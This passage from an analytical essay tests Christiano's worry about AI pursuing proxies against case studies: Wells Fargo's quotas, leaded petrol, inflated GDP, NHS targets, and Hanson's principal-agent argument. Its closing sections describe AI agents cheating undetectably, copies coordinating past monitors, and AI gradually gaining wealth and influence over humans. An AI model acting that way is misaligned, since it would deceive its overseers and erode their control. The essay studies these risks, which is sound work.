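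Governments are no closer to agreement. According to the United Nations (2026), some contributors to the talks want no headline number, some want a few, and others want a single index. The talks are due to resume in November 2026 and to lead to negotiations on a General Assembly resolution. Statistical offices publish GDP every quarter, whereas several of the proposed indicators arrive two to four years late, so a finance minister who wants to know how the country is doing now will look at GDP. This is a small-scale example of Paul Christiano's point about easily measured goals.

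### When a government grades itself

The comparison so far has assumed that the GDP figures are accurate, but a government that wants credit for growth can inflate them. In *How Much Should We Trust the Dictator's GDP Growth Estimates?*, Martinez (2022) used satellite data to look for signs of this.

Satellites record how much light each country gives off at night, which tends to increase with economic activity and is much harder to fake than a statistic. According to the Becker Friedman Institute's summary of the study, Martinez compared these recordings with GDP data for 184 countries between 1992 and 2013. He separated democracies from autocracies using ratings by Freedom House, an American organization that monitors political rights, and estimated how much reported GDP rises in each group when night light rises by 1%. If governments reported honestly, and light followed activity in the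 same way everywhere, the estimate should be the same for both groups.

The same increase in night-time light came with more reported GDP growth in autocracies than in democracies. Martinez estimates that autocracies overstate yearly growth by about 35%, so true growth of 2% is reported as 2.7%. At these rates, an economy that had really grown by 49% after 20 years would appear to have grown by 70%.

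Innocent differences in how autocracies use electricity also seem unlikely to explain the gap. In an earlier draft, dated April 2018, Martinez found that economic structure, the quality of statistical offices, urbanization and access to electricity could not explain it. He also found that the gap widened in years of low growth and before elections, when a government has more reason to exaggerate. There is no obvious reason for an honest difference in street lighting to grow just before an election.

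The evidence is indirect. It describes autocracies on average, so it cannot show whether any particular government exaggerates its figures. It also uses democracies as the baseline, so it would miss any exaggeration common to both kinds of regime. But the pattern is what one would expect if the people reporting a number benefit when it is high. Martinez told the broadcaster VOA (2022) that in democracies journalists and opposition politicians question the figures, and citizens can often demand the underlying records. He hypothesizes that these checks are largely missing elsewhere.

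This resembles Christiano's example of a police force that improves its score by suppressing complaints, except that here satellite readings of night light provided a separate check. The readings were useful partly because no government was trying to raise them. If aid or loans depended on night light, an autocrat could raise the readings by installing more lamps.

### What firms keep and what they leave out

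GDP adds up a whole economy, but profit guides the decisions of individual firms. The most striking evidence for profit as a proxy for welfare comes from the economist William Nordhaus, who estimated that innovating firms keep only 2.2% of the total gains from innovation (discussed on the economics site Econlib, 2004). The rest goes to consumers and other producers.

The Econlib writer could not follow how Nordhaus arrived at exactly 2.2%, and advised against treating the number as definitive. A low figure was still unsurprising, because corporate profits were only 10 or 15% of GDP, and much of that was an ordinary return on buildings and equipment, which left little to count as a reward for innovation.

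If the estimate is even roughly right, it supports the sceptics. Firms seeking profit kept about $2.20 of every $100 of benefit from their inventions, and the rest went to others, mostly without the firms intending it.

Even so, profit doesn't closely track benefit. A firm's profit from an invention is *s* × *V*, where *V* is the total value the invention creates and *s* is the share the firm keeps. If *s* never changed, a firm could raise its profit only by creating more value, and profit would be an excellent proxy however small the share was. But firms can also raise *s* by tying customers to their products or keeping imitators out. A firm that moves its share from 2.2% to 4.4% this way doubles its profit without inventing anything. The smaller the usual share, the more there is to gain from raising it. Nordhaus's figure is therefore reassuring about how firms have behaved, or have had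 to behave, but less reassuring about what a more thorough search for profit would find.

His estimate also concerns the benefits of innovation, not the harm that firms do. *Environmental Accounting for Pollution in the United States Economy* (Muller, Mendelsohn and Nordhaus, 2011) estimates one such harm, the air pollution damage caused by each American industry. It multiplies the harm from one more unit of each pollutant by the amount the industry emitted. The American Economic Association's *Executive Summary* of the paper notes that national accounts treat output in much the same way, as a price times a quantity.

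They then compared the damage with each industry's value added, which is its sales minus what it buys from other firms. Value added pays wages and profits, and its total across all industries is roughly GDP. The damage exceeded value added in solid waste combustion, sewage treatment, stone quarrying, marinas, and oil-fired and coal-fired power plants. Coal power did between $0.80 and $5.60 of damage for every dollar of value it added. At the low end of that range, it added slightly more value than it did damage. At the high end, each dollar it added to GDP came with several dollars of harm to people who were not compensated.

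It doesn't follow that the country should have closed these industries. Value added depends on market prices, and a household that loses its electricity loses far more than the price on its bill. Sewage treatment is an even clearer case, since its main benefit is preventing disease, and hardly any of that benefit appears in the plant's revenue. Muller and colleagues show that profit and value added can give the wrong sign for a whole industry. A power company could look productive in its own accounts and in the nation's while subtracting from welfare, and reducing its pollution would usually have made its own accounts look worse.

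These findings are compatible with the high correlations between countries. A few damaging industries make up a small part of a rich economy, so a national average mostly hides them. Jones and Klenow's score would reflect the pollution only to the extent that it shortened lives. A proxy that tracks welfare well across countries can therefore still be a bad guide to what a particular firm should do next.

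### How much can the record prove?

GDP and welfare have moved together fairly closely, and firms have created far more value than they kept. Even if both findings are settled, a sceptic needs a further argument to forecast from them what will happen when AI systems pursue proxies much harder than people have.

However, societies have pursued GDP rather gently. Jones and Klenow point out that long working hours and heavy investment raise GDP but have drawbacks that GDP does not measure. In their data, the average American worked 877 hours a year out of a possible 5,840, counting 16 hours a day. A government that cared only about GDP would have pushed people to work far more. It could also have told parents to swap children with their neighbours every morning and pay each other a nanny's wages, which would raise GDP without improving anyone's life. Governments have not used these methods because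 they also care about other things, or because voters would remove them from office.

A correlation of 0.98 among countries that didn't use such methods is little evidence about countries that did, because the options with the highest scores are often the ones where the proxy differs most from the goal, as with the Hanoi household that had five hundred rat tails. The objection's second premise, that people have pursued proxies increasingly hard, may well be true. But if that pressure started very low, it could still be low after rising for two centuries.

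The sample also has survivorship bias, because Jones and Klenow could compare only countries that existed in the years they studied and had usable statistics. The Soviet Union, which pursued output targets for its factories with unusual determination, had dissolved by then. Russia is in the data and has the second-widest gap between income and welfare among the 13 countries, though the chaos of the 1990s may explain that gap just as well as Soviet planning does.

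A record of survival is especially weak evidence about disasters that would leave nobody to study them. Suppose each century of pursuing proxy metrics had carried a one-in-five chance of ending civilization. Civilization would still have a 64% chance of surviving two centuries, and only then would there be historians to look back on them. Those historians would find no such disaster in the record, whether the risk had been large or small.

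The survival problem weakens the historical record as evidence against sudden catastrophe much more than as evidence against gradual decline, and the sceptics mostly use the record for the second purpose. Part I of Christiano's essay describes a gradual decline, in which a society slowly loses control while its members are alive and, for a while, growing richer. If earlier societies had declined like that, many of their people would have been around to write about it, and we would expect to find their complaints.

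A more basic difficulty is that hardly anyone has tried to maximize GDP. Policymakers use it to spot recessions, allocate resources and compare their countries with others. But no one person or body controls it, because it is the sum of what millions of households and firms do for their own reasons. A finance ministry can only influence it slightly, months in advance, while also worrying about prices, debt and the next election. GDP has mostly served as a measure, and a measure can stay accurate for a long time when nobody is rewarded for changing it. In outcome-based training, by contrast, the score determines which behaviour the system repeats.

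Martinez's autocrats come closer to being rewarded for reported growth, since good figures help them stay in power without much scrutiny. The reported figures diverged further from the light visible at night where the reward was greater and the scrutiny weaker. This is one study of one kind of cheating, but it is more relevant to the dispute than a correlation across 152 countries because it concerns leaders who had a reason and the means to inflate the figures.

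Profit is a fairer test than GDP because firms do set out to raise it, and managers lose their jobs when they fail. Firms have pursued profit for centuries with fairly good results, but they did so while competitors could undercut them, courts could fine them and customers could leave. The value of this record as evidence about AI depends on how much of the good result was due to those constraints.

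## How well do competition, regulation and reputation correct bad metrics?

Sceptics credit competitors, courts and customers with keeping the pursuit of profit within bounds. Such constraints are central to a theory by John and colleagues. Agents who gain by raising a score are under pressure to find easy ways to do it, as the rat breeders of Hanoi did, and higher stakes increase that pressure. But John and colleagues argue that the proxy diverges from the goal only when nothing counterbalances the pressure.

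Market competition can correct bad metrics inside a company. Lincoln Electric, an American manufacturer, once paid its typists for every key they struck, and some of them apparently spent their lunch hours tapping the same key repeatedly. A company that pays for useless keystrokes has higher costs than a rival that pays for finished letters. If its managers keep too many such schemes, profits fall, and in the worst case the company goes bankrupt. John and colleagues therefore call market selection a "hard constraint" on proxy failure within a business. They contrast this with a story, which they describe as apocryphal, about a Soviet nail factory. It produced millions of flimsy nails when planners rewarded it for the number it made, and one immense nail when they rewarded weight instead.

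John and colleagues claim that proxy failure stays limited when whoever chose the proxy is also under pressure. Market selection therefore does little for outsiders harmed by a firm's pursuit of profit, and they mention taxes on carbon emissions as one remedy. Somebody outside the market has to impose such a tax, which brings the proxy closer to the goal by making a firm's profit fall as its emissions rise.

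The theory is hard to refute as it stands, because one can always attribute a metric's failure to weak counterbalancing pressure and its success to sufficient pressure. John and colleagues point out that economists have tended to treat the survival of a practice in real companies as evidence that it is optimal. They also suggest that a new way of gaming a metric may flourish for a while because the market has not yet had time to react. To find out whether corrective mechanisms work, we need to know what a correction requires and how long it takes.

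### What a correction requires

Correcting a bad metric requires someone to notice the harm, trace it to the metric, want to change the metric, and have the power to do so. Different people can meet these four conditions, but all four must be met. If each has an 80% chance of being met within ten years, independently of the others, the chance that all four are met is 0.8⁴, or about 41%.

| Mechanism | Who notices the harm | Who traces it to the metric | Who wants change | What forces the change |
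|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition | Customers who get a worse deal | Often nobody | Customers and rival firms | Lost sales, eventually bankruptcy |
| Regulation | Inspectors, and people who complain to them | Examiners who can see the firm's records | Officials, especially if voters press them | Fines, bans and limits on business |
| Litigation | Injured people | Lawyers who can demand internal documents | Claimants who hope to win damages | Court orders and settlements |
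| Reputation | Customers, employees and journalists | Journalists, if somebody talks to them | People who might deal with the firm next | Loss of customers, investors and staff |

Competition can correct a bad metric even if nobody understands what went wrong, because a firm with a bad bonus scheme can lose business to a firm with a better one. But this works only if customers can tell that they are getting a worse deal. Litigation is much slower, though a lawsuit can force a company to hand over documents it would never have shown to a customer. Regulators usually have the most power, but they often depend on the firms they supervise for information. Damage to a firm's reputation can affect it within days, but only through people whose business it wants.

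The mechanisms also trigger one another. A newspaper story may lead to a lawsuit, which may attract a regulator. This happened at Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, and the record is detailed enough to date each step.

### Wells Fargo's sales quotas

Wells Fargo built its retail division, the Community Bank, around cross-selling, or selling additional products to existing customers. The bank wanted customers to do more of their banking with it, and used the number of products sold as a proxy. One of its main initiatives in 2006, "Going for Gr-Eight", promoted doubling the number of products per customer to eight.

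The most detailed account is the *Sales Practices Investigation Report* (2017) by the independent directors of Wells Fargo's board, for which lawyers held 100 interviews and searched more than 35 million documents. Head office set sales targets each year and passed them down to regions, branches and individual bankers. In early 2012 a banker who made about nine qualifying sales a day could earn a quarterly bonus of $250, and one who made 13 could earn $800. Fear seems to have mattered more than the bonuses. Managers ranked employees against one another, and some phoned branches several times a day to ask about sales. People inside the bank called the targets "50/50 plans" because head office expected only half the regions to meet them.

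Bankers could meet a quota by finding out what customers needed and selling it to them. They could also talk customers into duplicate accounts, or sign up their own relatives (one branch manager's teenage daughter had 24 accounts). Some forged signatures and opened accounts without telling anyone.

According to the Department of Justice's *Wells Fargo Agrees to Pay $3 Billion*, Wells Fargo later admitted that top managers of the Community Bank knew about the cheating by 2002. Internal investigators counted 63 cases in 2000 and expected 680 in 2004. In an August 2004 report, one investigator traced the cheating to the quotas, because employees felt they could not meet their goals honestly and feared losing their jobs. The investigator recommended that the bank consider reducing or abolishing the goals, and noted that two other banks had dismissed far fewer people for cheating after revising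 their incentive schemes.

By August 2004 someone had noticed the problem, found the cause, and proposed the remedy that Wells Fargo adopted twelve years later. The report went to the chief auditor, a senior employment lawyer and several others. The directors' lawyers found no evidence that it went any higher. A memorandum to Carrie Tolstedt, who then ran regional banking and later the whole Community Bank, did not mention the report's contents.

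In an email that same year, Tolstedt warned that a bank that paid its staff for daily sales alone was "asking for trouble", but as head of the Community Bank she kept the quotas. She and her senior colleagues worried that stricter quality rules would also reduce sales of useful accounts. Her head of planning reportedly thought it acceptable to sell ten poor accounts to get one good one. When regional managers complained that the targets were producing junk accounts, head office suspected them of negotiating for easier targets.

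The bank punished many cheats instead of correcting the metric. In November 2013 the chief executive, John Stumpf, learned that it was dismissing about 1% of the division's staff each year for sales violations. He and Tolstedt took this as good news because it seemed to show that nearly everyone was honest. But the figure counted only those caught, and the bank caught another 1% every year. The bank's auditors also rated its controls "Effective" because investigators were finding cheats and managers were dismissing them.

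#### The second proxy

Wells Fargo did try to fix the proxy. In 2002 it began tracking the funding rate, the share of new accounts in which customers deposited more than a trivial sum. This was sensible, because someone who never asked for an account is unlikely to fund it. From 2010, district managers whose funding rate fell below 85% risked losing part of their bonus.

Some employees responded by moving customers' money into the new accounts without permission, which the bank called "simulated funding". Others entered false telephone numbers so that the bank could not ask customers whether they were satisfied. One branch manager and her staff removed at least 192 customers' numbers in this way. Paul Christiano predicts that people will game repaired proxies and that pressure on a proxy will corrupt the means of discovering its failure, and both happened at the bank on a small scale.

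Even so, the funding rate remained informative. It fell from about 90% in 2005 to below 80% in 2012, while the quotas got harder to meet, then rose above 95% by 2016. Consultants removed the suspected cases of simulated funding from the Los Angeles figures and found the same trends. Head office had this warning for years, but the people who could have acted on it chose to tolerate the problem.

#### Why outsiders took so long

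Customers could not leave the bank over accounts they didn't know about. Investors watched the average number of products per household, but the fraud barely changed it. Removing every account that customers never funded would have changed the average by at most 0.02, for example from 6.16 to 6.14. The junk accounts cost the bank money, but not enough for a rival to drive it out of business. The market selection that John and colleagues describe was therefore very weak here.

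The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a federal agency that supervises national banks, had much better information. Its *Lessons Learned Review of Supervision of Sales Practices at Wells Fargo* (2017) describes a meeting on 13 January 2010 at which examiners asked Tolstedt about 700 whistleblower complaints of cheating on incentive plans. She replied that the bank's culture encouraged people to complain and that it dealt with valid complaints. The reviewers found no evidence that the examiners investigated the cause further. The agency planned to sample and test incentive pay in 2011 and 2013, but did not do so in either year.

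In January 2014 the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) told Wells Fargo that it had found no feature of the bank's incentive programme that would encourage aggressive selling, although the Los Angeles Times had already published two articles about the abuses. The OCC's review of its own supervision is fairly credible, because an agency has little reason to invent such failures. *Prior to 2015, OCC Missed Opportunities* (2021), an audit by the US Treasury's inspector general, also concluded that the OCC could have acted sooner.

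It is harder to establish what Wells Fargo's directors knew. The directors write that managers did not list sales practices among the bank's noteworthy risks until February 2014. The OCC, however, found that the board had received regular reports since 2005 showing that sales violations caused more internal complaints than anything else. The directors concede that such cheating had appeared in one committee's papers since at least 2002, in reports of up to 150 pages. They were investigating a failure they might be blamed for, so their account of what they knew deserves some caution.

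The newspaper articles, published in October and December 2013, had more effect than anything before them. Allegations of misconduct peaked that quarter and then declined, though the bank had already begun to slow the growth of its targets. The bank did not recognize that simulated funding could cost customers money in fees until the Los Angeles City Attorney sued in May 2015.

On 8 September 2016, Wells Fargo settled with Los Angeles and two federal agencies for $185 million over as many as 2.1 million unauthorized accounts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Wells Fargo sales practices report*. These included 1,534,280 deposit accounts that customers may not have authorized. Virginia Business' *Fed lifts restrictions placed on Wells Fargo in 2018* puts the later count at roughly 3.5 million accounts that customers did not want or need. The directors say they learned only from the settlement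 that the bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees. Five days after the settlement, the bank announced that it would abolish its sales quotas.

Those five days show how quickly the bank's leaders could act once they wanted to. Stumpf resigned in October, and the board took back or withheld more than $180 million in pay from senior managers. The heaviest penalties came after the bank had announced the end of the quotas. In February 2018 the Federal Reserve barred the bank from growing, and two years later the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations. *Wells Fargo's seven-year freeze sees rivals surge ahead* reports that its peers' assets grew by between 18.5% and 141.8% during the freeze. The Federal Reserve lifted the limit in June 2025 (Federal Reserve, 2025), and Bloomberg's *Wells Fargo Free of Consent Orders for First Time in 15 Years* (2026) reports that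 the last public enforcement order ended in March 2026.

| Event | Date | Time since the 2004 report |
|---|---|---|
| Internal report blames the quotas | August 2004 | |
| Federal examiners ask about 700 complaints | January 2010 | 5 years 5 months |
| First newspaper article | October 2013 | 9 years 2 months |
| Los Angeles sues | May 2015 | 10 years 9 months |
| $185 million settlement; bank announces end of quotas | September 2016 | 12 years 1 month |
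| Federal Reserve limits the bank's growth | February 2018 | 13 years 6 months |
| $3 billion settlement | February 2020 | 15 years 6 months |
| Federal Reserve lifts the limit | June 2025 | 20 years 10 months |

A sceptic can fairly count this as a correction. The quotas ended, the people responsible were punished, and other banks had a strong reason to avoid the same mistake. But the correction was slow, and the case was fairly easy to correct because the cheating was illegal, the victims were the bank's own customers, and the scheme made the bank little money.

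### Leaded petrol

Leaded petrol was a harder case because the harm fell mostly on bystanders. In December 1921 Thomas Midgley, an engineer at General Motors, found that tetraethyl lead stopped engine knock, in which fuel ignites at the wrong moment. The compound was very cheap and allowed more powerful engines. Filling stations began selling petrol containing it in 1923. Refiners profited and drivers got better performance, but neither paid for the harm caused by lead from the exhaust.

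In October 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning after an accident at a Standard Oil laboratory in New Jersey, and dozens more fell ill. *A "Gift of God"?* (Rosner and Markowitz, 1985) describes the public health controversy that followed. The manufacturer suspended sales, and in May 1925 the US Surgeon General held a conference at which critics such as the physician Alice Hamilton warned of the danger to the public. A committee then studied garage workers and drivers for a few months and found no good grounds for a ban. It recommended further research because the effects of long exposure might take years to appear.

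The lead and car industries funded most of that research for about four decades. Its leading figure, Robert Kehoe, argued that lead was naturally present in the body and harmless below a certain level. In 1965 the geochemist Clair Patterson challenged this. He had been measuring lead in rocks to date them, and kept finding contamination everywhere. He concluded that modern people carried far more lead than their ancestors, so Kehoe's "natural" level was already the result of pollution.

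Lead was removed from petrol partly because of rules on other pollutants. After the Clean Air Act of 1970, American carmakers turned to catalytic converters to reduce those pollutants. Lead ruins converters, so carmakers needed unleaded fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency also began to limit lead on health grounds, and its rules survived a lawsuit by the manufacturer in 1976. Annest and colleagues (1983), in *Chronological Trend in Blood Lead Levels between 1976 and 1980*, found that average lead levels in Americans' blood fell by about 37% over those four years, closely following the fall in lead used in petrol. The United States banned leaded petrol for road vehicles in 1996. Algeria, the last country to sell it for cars, stopped in July 2021.

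The worldwide phase-out of leaded petrol finished 98 years after the first sale. The UN Environment Programme, which led the campaign in poorer countries, estimates that the phase-out prevents more than 1.2 million premature deaths a year. Competition didn't help at first, and probably made things worse. A driver who paid more for unleaded petrol would have had a slightly worse engine and breathed almost the same air, so a refiner who gave up lead would have lost customers to one who didn't.

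The refiners also controlled much of the evidence. Five dead workers are easy to notice, but detecting slight poisoning across a whole population requires measuring the lead in the blood of people who seem healthy and knowing how much would otherwise be there. Lead also permanently damages children's developing brains, so a later ban could not undo the harm to those who had already grown up, the way Wells Fargo could refund a fee.

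### Penalties and detection across many firms

Two cases cannot show how often correction works. Karpoff, Lee and Martin (2008), in *The Cost to Firms of Cooking the Books*, studied 585 American firms that regulators pursued for misleading investors between 1978 and 2002. Legal penalties averaged only $23.5 million per firm. To measure the damage to reputation, they took the fall in a firm's share value when the news came out, then subtracted the part that reversed the earlier inflation of the share price and the part due to expected legal penalties. They attributed the rest to lost reputation, since customers, lenders and investors would now offer the firm worse terms.

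For every dollar by which a firm had inflated its value, it lost that dollar and about $3.08 more. Legal penalties accounted for 36 cents of the extra loss and lost reputation for $2.71. This is good evidence for the sceptics, because it shows that a market can punish deception heavily even when the courts are lenient. But the reputation figure is what remains after the other losses are subtracted, so it also includes the effect of anything else investors learned from the news.

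Reputation protects some victims much better than others. *The Reputational Penalties for Environmental Violations* (Karpoff, Lott and Wehrly, 2005) examines firms that had broken environmental laws. Their share values fell by about as much as the legal penalties would explain, which leaves little or no reputational loss. Investors have reason to distrust a firm that has deceived them, but someone who buys paint from a polluting factory gets the same paint. The law therefore has to provide almost all of the deterrent against harm to outsiders.

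A penalty also deters people only if they expect someone to catch them. Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2023), in *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, estimated how much fraud nobody finds. They used the collapse of Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited the energy company Enron. Its clients suddenly had to find new auditors, who had every reason to look hard at the books. Suppose this scrutiny uncovered every fraud among those clients, and that they had been no more dishonest than other firms. The share of fraud that people detect in normal times is then

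*p* = *F*(other firms) / *F*(former Andersen clients),

where *F* is the share of firms in each group whose frauds came to light. They found that *p* is about one third. If the new auditors missed some frauds, the true share is lower still. They also estimate that about 10% of large public companies in the United States commit securities fraud in a given year, with a range of 7% to 14%.

Combining the two studies gives a very rough estimate of the deterrent. If a firm loses an extra $3.08 for each inflated dollar when it is caught, but has only a one-in-three chance of being caught, its expected extra loss is about $1.03 per inflated dollar. That may still deter an owner who weighs expected losses, but it is less likely to deter a manager who expects to collect a bonus and leave.

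A list of exposed scandals includes only the cases somebody noticed, so it makes detection look more reliable than it is. These estimates of undetected fraud concern securities fraud in public companies, where auditors, journalists and short sellers (investors who profit when a share price falls) are all looking. Fewer people look for proxy failures that break no law.

### When a corrective mechanism fails or reverses

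Firms can compete by being lenient. New York State requires regular emissions tests on vehicles and licenses private garages to run them. The tests are meant to make the air cleaner, but drivers want a certificate. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 garages and found that garages with more competitors nearby passed more vehicles. These garages were also more likely to lose the customers whose vehicles they failed, which gave them a reason to be lenient. Where rules restricted prices, new garages seem to have used easy passes to attract customers.

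The study is observational, so some unmeasured difference between neighbourhoods could explain part of the pattern. But customers noticed which garages were strict and punished them by leaving after a failed test, as one would expect if competition caused the leniency. Customers wanted lenient tests, which defeated the tests' purpose, and the people who would breathe the exhaust had no say. Adding competitors to a market like this increases the pressure on garages to optimize for the wrong proxy.

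During China's Great Leap Forward, the campaign of rapid collectivization and industrialization that Mao Zedong launched in 1958, the people in charge punished those who tried to correct harvest figures. Local officials won praise for large harvests and risked punishment for small ones, so they reported harvests that did not exist. The government at first claimed a 1958 grain harvest of 375 million tonnes, but the real figure was closer to 200 million. It then based the amount of grain peasants had to hand over partly on such claims. If a district harvests 100 tonnes but reports 180, a levy of 25% on the reported harvest takes 45 tonnes, nearly half of the actual harvest.

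Villagers knew they were starving, and many officials knew why. In July 1959 the defence minister, Peng Dehuai, criticized the campaign in a private letter to Mao. Mao removed him from office and began a new drive against "rightists", which made honest reporting even more dangerous. The 1959 harvest was much smaller, but the government collected a larger share of it.

*The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine* (Meng, Qian and Yared, 2015) cites estimates of 16.5 to 45 million deaths. It finds that rural death rates were higher in regions that produced more food per person, the reverse of the usual pattern. It attributes this to a procurement system that took more from productive regions and could not adjust when harvests fell short. False reports were therefore only part of the cause. The inflexible system would have done damage even if officials had been honest, but honest reports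 would have given the government a reason to take less.

A sceptic may answer that China had no free press, opposition parties or independent courts, so the famine confirms that corrective mechanisms matter. It does, which supports the sceptics' fourth premise. But it also shows that some economies have pursued proxies without those mechanisms. The famine should be included in any record of how modern governments have handled their metrics, because leaving it out on the grounds that correction failed would make correction look more reliable than it was.

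Targets for the English National Health Service had more mixed results. From 2001 the government gave hospitals star ratings, based mostly on a few key targets, and managers of poorly rated hospitals could lose their jobs. One target was for patients to spend no more than four hours in accident and emergency departments. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) reports that the share of patients who stayed longer fell from 23% in 2002 to 5.3% in the spring of 2004.

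They also found a good deal of gaming. Some hospitals kept patients waiting in ambulances outside, because the four hours began only when the patient came in. Some ambulance services changed their records so that more responses appeared to meet their eight-minute target. In 2004–05, hospitals reported that 96% of emergency patients had left within four hours, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey said they had.

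The improvement was still real, at least for planned operations. Propper and colleagues (2008), in *Did "Targets and Terror" Reduce Waiting Times in England for Hospital Care?*, compared England with Scotland, which did not use the same regime, and found that long waits fell more in England. A proxy that partly fails can still leave people better off than having no target. Bevan and Hood mainly objected that the government made little effort to audit the figures, and they recommended closer checks and less predictable targets. Manheim (2020), in *Building Less Flawed Metrics*, suggests similar methods, including secrecy, random checks, a wider variety of measures, and choosing the exact measure after the work is done. Each makes it harder to aim at the score alone, though secrecy also reduces trust in the system.

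### Conditions for successful correction

In the cases where correction worked, somebody who did not benefit from the metric had evidence about the goal. At Wells Fargo this was a newspaper, and then a city's lawyers. For leaded petrol it was a geochemist who had originally been studying the age of rocks. A survey of patients provided a check on English hospitals, and satellite readings of night light provide one on autocrats' GDP figures. All of these checks depended on someone the metric's owner could not easily silence. A firm or government that controls both the score and all the evidence about the goal can go wrong for a very long time.

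Evidence alone achieved little. Wells Fargo's investigator correctly diagnosed the problem in 2004, and federal examiners had 700 complaints in 2010. Change came when someone with power also had a reason to want it. The Los Angeles City Attorney could sue, and carmakers needed unleaded fuel to protect their catalytic converters. Having a replacement available also helped. Refiners knew other ways to prevent knock, and in January 2017 Wells Fargo introduced bonuses that rewarded customer service instead of sales. Manheim sensibly advises organizations to imagine, before adopting a metric, how people might game it, but Tolstedt's 2004 email shows that a manager can foresee the gaming and still keep the metric.

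The remaining condition is that the harm must build up slowly enough for people to stop it in time. The length of the delay alone is therefore a poor measure of failure. Wells Fargo took twelve years to end its quotas, but most of the damage was small and the bank could repay it. China's leaders retreated from the Great Leap Forward within about four years, but by then tens of millions of people may have died. If a proxy does harm at a steady rate *r* for a time *T* before anyone corrects it, the total harm is *r* × *T*, so when *r* doubles, people have to correct the proxy in half the time to keep the total the same.

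## Does the economics of delegation show that more capable agents are safe?

Robin Hanson bases his version of the objection on principal-agent theory, the branch of economics that studies delegation. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?* (2019), he argues that this theory gives little support to Christiano's fears. His argument does not seem to depend on how quickly courts and newspapers catch a bad metric.

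Any agent has to receive at least enough to cover the resources it uses. Many agents earn more because principals cannot observe everything their agents know and do. Economists call the extra an agency rent. Even if the agent earns no rent, the principal may get less of what it wanted, which Hanson calls agency failure.

Hanson's example is a rich twelve-year-old, perhaps a king or queen, who needs agents to manage a fortune or a kingdom. He gives no figures, but some invented ones show where rents come from. Suppose a young queen wants an adviser to negotiate a trade deal worth 100 gold coins. An adviser who works hard succeeds 90% of the time, and one who idles succeeds 50% of the time. Working hard costs the adviser the equivalent of 8 coins. The queen can see whether the deal succeeds but not how hard anyone worked, so she offers a bonus *b* for success. The adviser will work only if

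0.9*b* − 8 ≥ 0.5*b*

so the bonus must be at least 20 coins. On average she pays 18 coins for work that cost the adviser 8, and the difference of 10 is the agency rent. She keeps 72 coins on average, compared with 82 if she could watch the adviser work and 50 if she offered no bonus.

Hanson finds it plausible that such losses grow roughly in proportion to the value of the activity. If the deal and the effort both double, the rent doubles to 20 coins, but the queen's share also doubles, to 144. He thinks the same could hold as AI becomes more capable. AI systems would gain more and people would lose more potential value, but people would still be better off overall. He reads Christiano's argument as requiring losses to grow so much faster than gains that people end up far worse off than before. Hanson knows of nothing in the academic literature that supports this.

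He adds that research on delegation has not shown smarter agents to be more troublesome, other things being equal. Its models usually assume perfectly rational agents, who are in effect infinitely smart, yet the rents and failures in these models are modest. He suspects that the child does better by choosing a smarter adviser, and also when all the available advisers become smarter.

Hanson concludes that the burden of argument lies with anyone who thinks AI is radically different from the agents economists have studied. He later insisted that he had claimed only this, after others said he treated the literature as strong evidence against Christiano. He also thought it was too early to work on the problem without knowing what powerful AI would look like. That was easier to believe in 2019, before firms began giving real work to AI agents.

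### What makes delegation harder

Economists have found many things that make delegation harder, and Hanson lists the main ones. AI would change several of them, though not all for the worse.

| What makes delegation harder, according to Hanson | What AI might change |
|---|---|
| Principals and other agents cannot see what an agent knows and does | Developers can record everything a system does, but people may not understand the record |
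| Information about results is noisy, or luck affects them as much as effort | Noise is low for results that arrive quickly, and high for those that take decades |
| Agents and principals are impatient and averse to risk | Training could push a system either way |
| Agents are unique | Developers can copy a system cheaply, which should make delegation easier |
| Principals can threaten more extreme outcomes | Developers can retrain a system or shut it down |
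| Agents can easily coordinate | Copies of one system may coordinate much more easily than human strangers |

The item about threats is puzzling because harsh penalties usually make delegation easier in simple models. If the queen could fine her adviser 10 coins for failure, a bonus of 10 would be enough to make the adviser work, and the rent would disappear.

Hidden actions and coordination seem the most worrying. According to *An Economy of AI Agents* (2025), AI agents might cheat in ways that people cannot detect, though other AI agents might be better at monitoring them. A monitor helps only if it doesn't share the first agent's faults, and the paper also warns that AI agents' errors may be more correlated than human errors. If one adviser in ten is dishonest, three advisers chosen independently will all be dishonest one time in a thousand, but three copies of one randomly chosen adviser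 will all be dishonest one time in ten.

Hanson's list includes information but not intelligence. Christiano replied that economists would normally model a smarter agent as one with more information. Hanson answered that only certain information causes trouble, such as what an agent knows about its own ability and effort, and that there is no obvious reason for smarter agents to have much more of that. Hanson's answer seems right for tasks whose results anyone can check, but it is less convincing when the work is too complicated for the principal to tell a careful job from a careless one.

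A cleverer adviser could leave the queen better or worse off. Suppose the adviser succeeds 95% of the time when working and still 50% when idling. The rent falls to about 9 coins and she keeps 78. But if the adviser succeeds 70% of the time when idling and still 90% when working, the necessary bonus rises to 40 coins. That is no longer worth paying, so she offers no bonus and keeps 70 coins, slightly less than she did with the duller adviser. Both changes are small, as Hanson would expect, but their direction depends on whether the extra cleverness improves the results of working or of idling.

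### Wealth and influence

Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who reported Garfinkel's remark about proxies, reviewed this literature in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?* (2020). For the review, they asked Christiano whether his scenario implied enormous agency rents. He said it did not. Ordinary rents would be enough for his scenario, because they would make AI systems collectively richer and give humans, until then "the sole superpower", a competitor. He compared this to the rise of China, which makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless it leads to conflict.

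On this view, most of the loss happens after the agent has done its job. Carlier and Davidson give the example of a worker who spends her wages on a gun and later shoots her employer. Despite the harm to the employer, the agency rent is no higher than if she had bought a bicycle. Agency models can estimate how much an agent extracts from a job, but they do not cover what it does with the proceeds.

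Those proceeds can add up over time. Suppose humans control 99% of the world's wealth and AI systems control 1%. If human wealth grows by 3% a year and AI wealth by 10%, after a century humans will be about 19 times richer, but their share of the total will have fallen to about 12%.

Christiano also described how the child ruler could lose influence without any theft or unusual rent. If the king next door gets much smarter advisers, the child has to rely more on advisers too, because the competition between the kingdoms becomes too complicated for a child to follow. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) describes a similar problem inside companies. An AI system that chooses which options managers see, and how to present the trade-offs, can gain real authority even though the managers still approve every decision.

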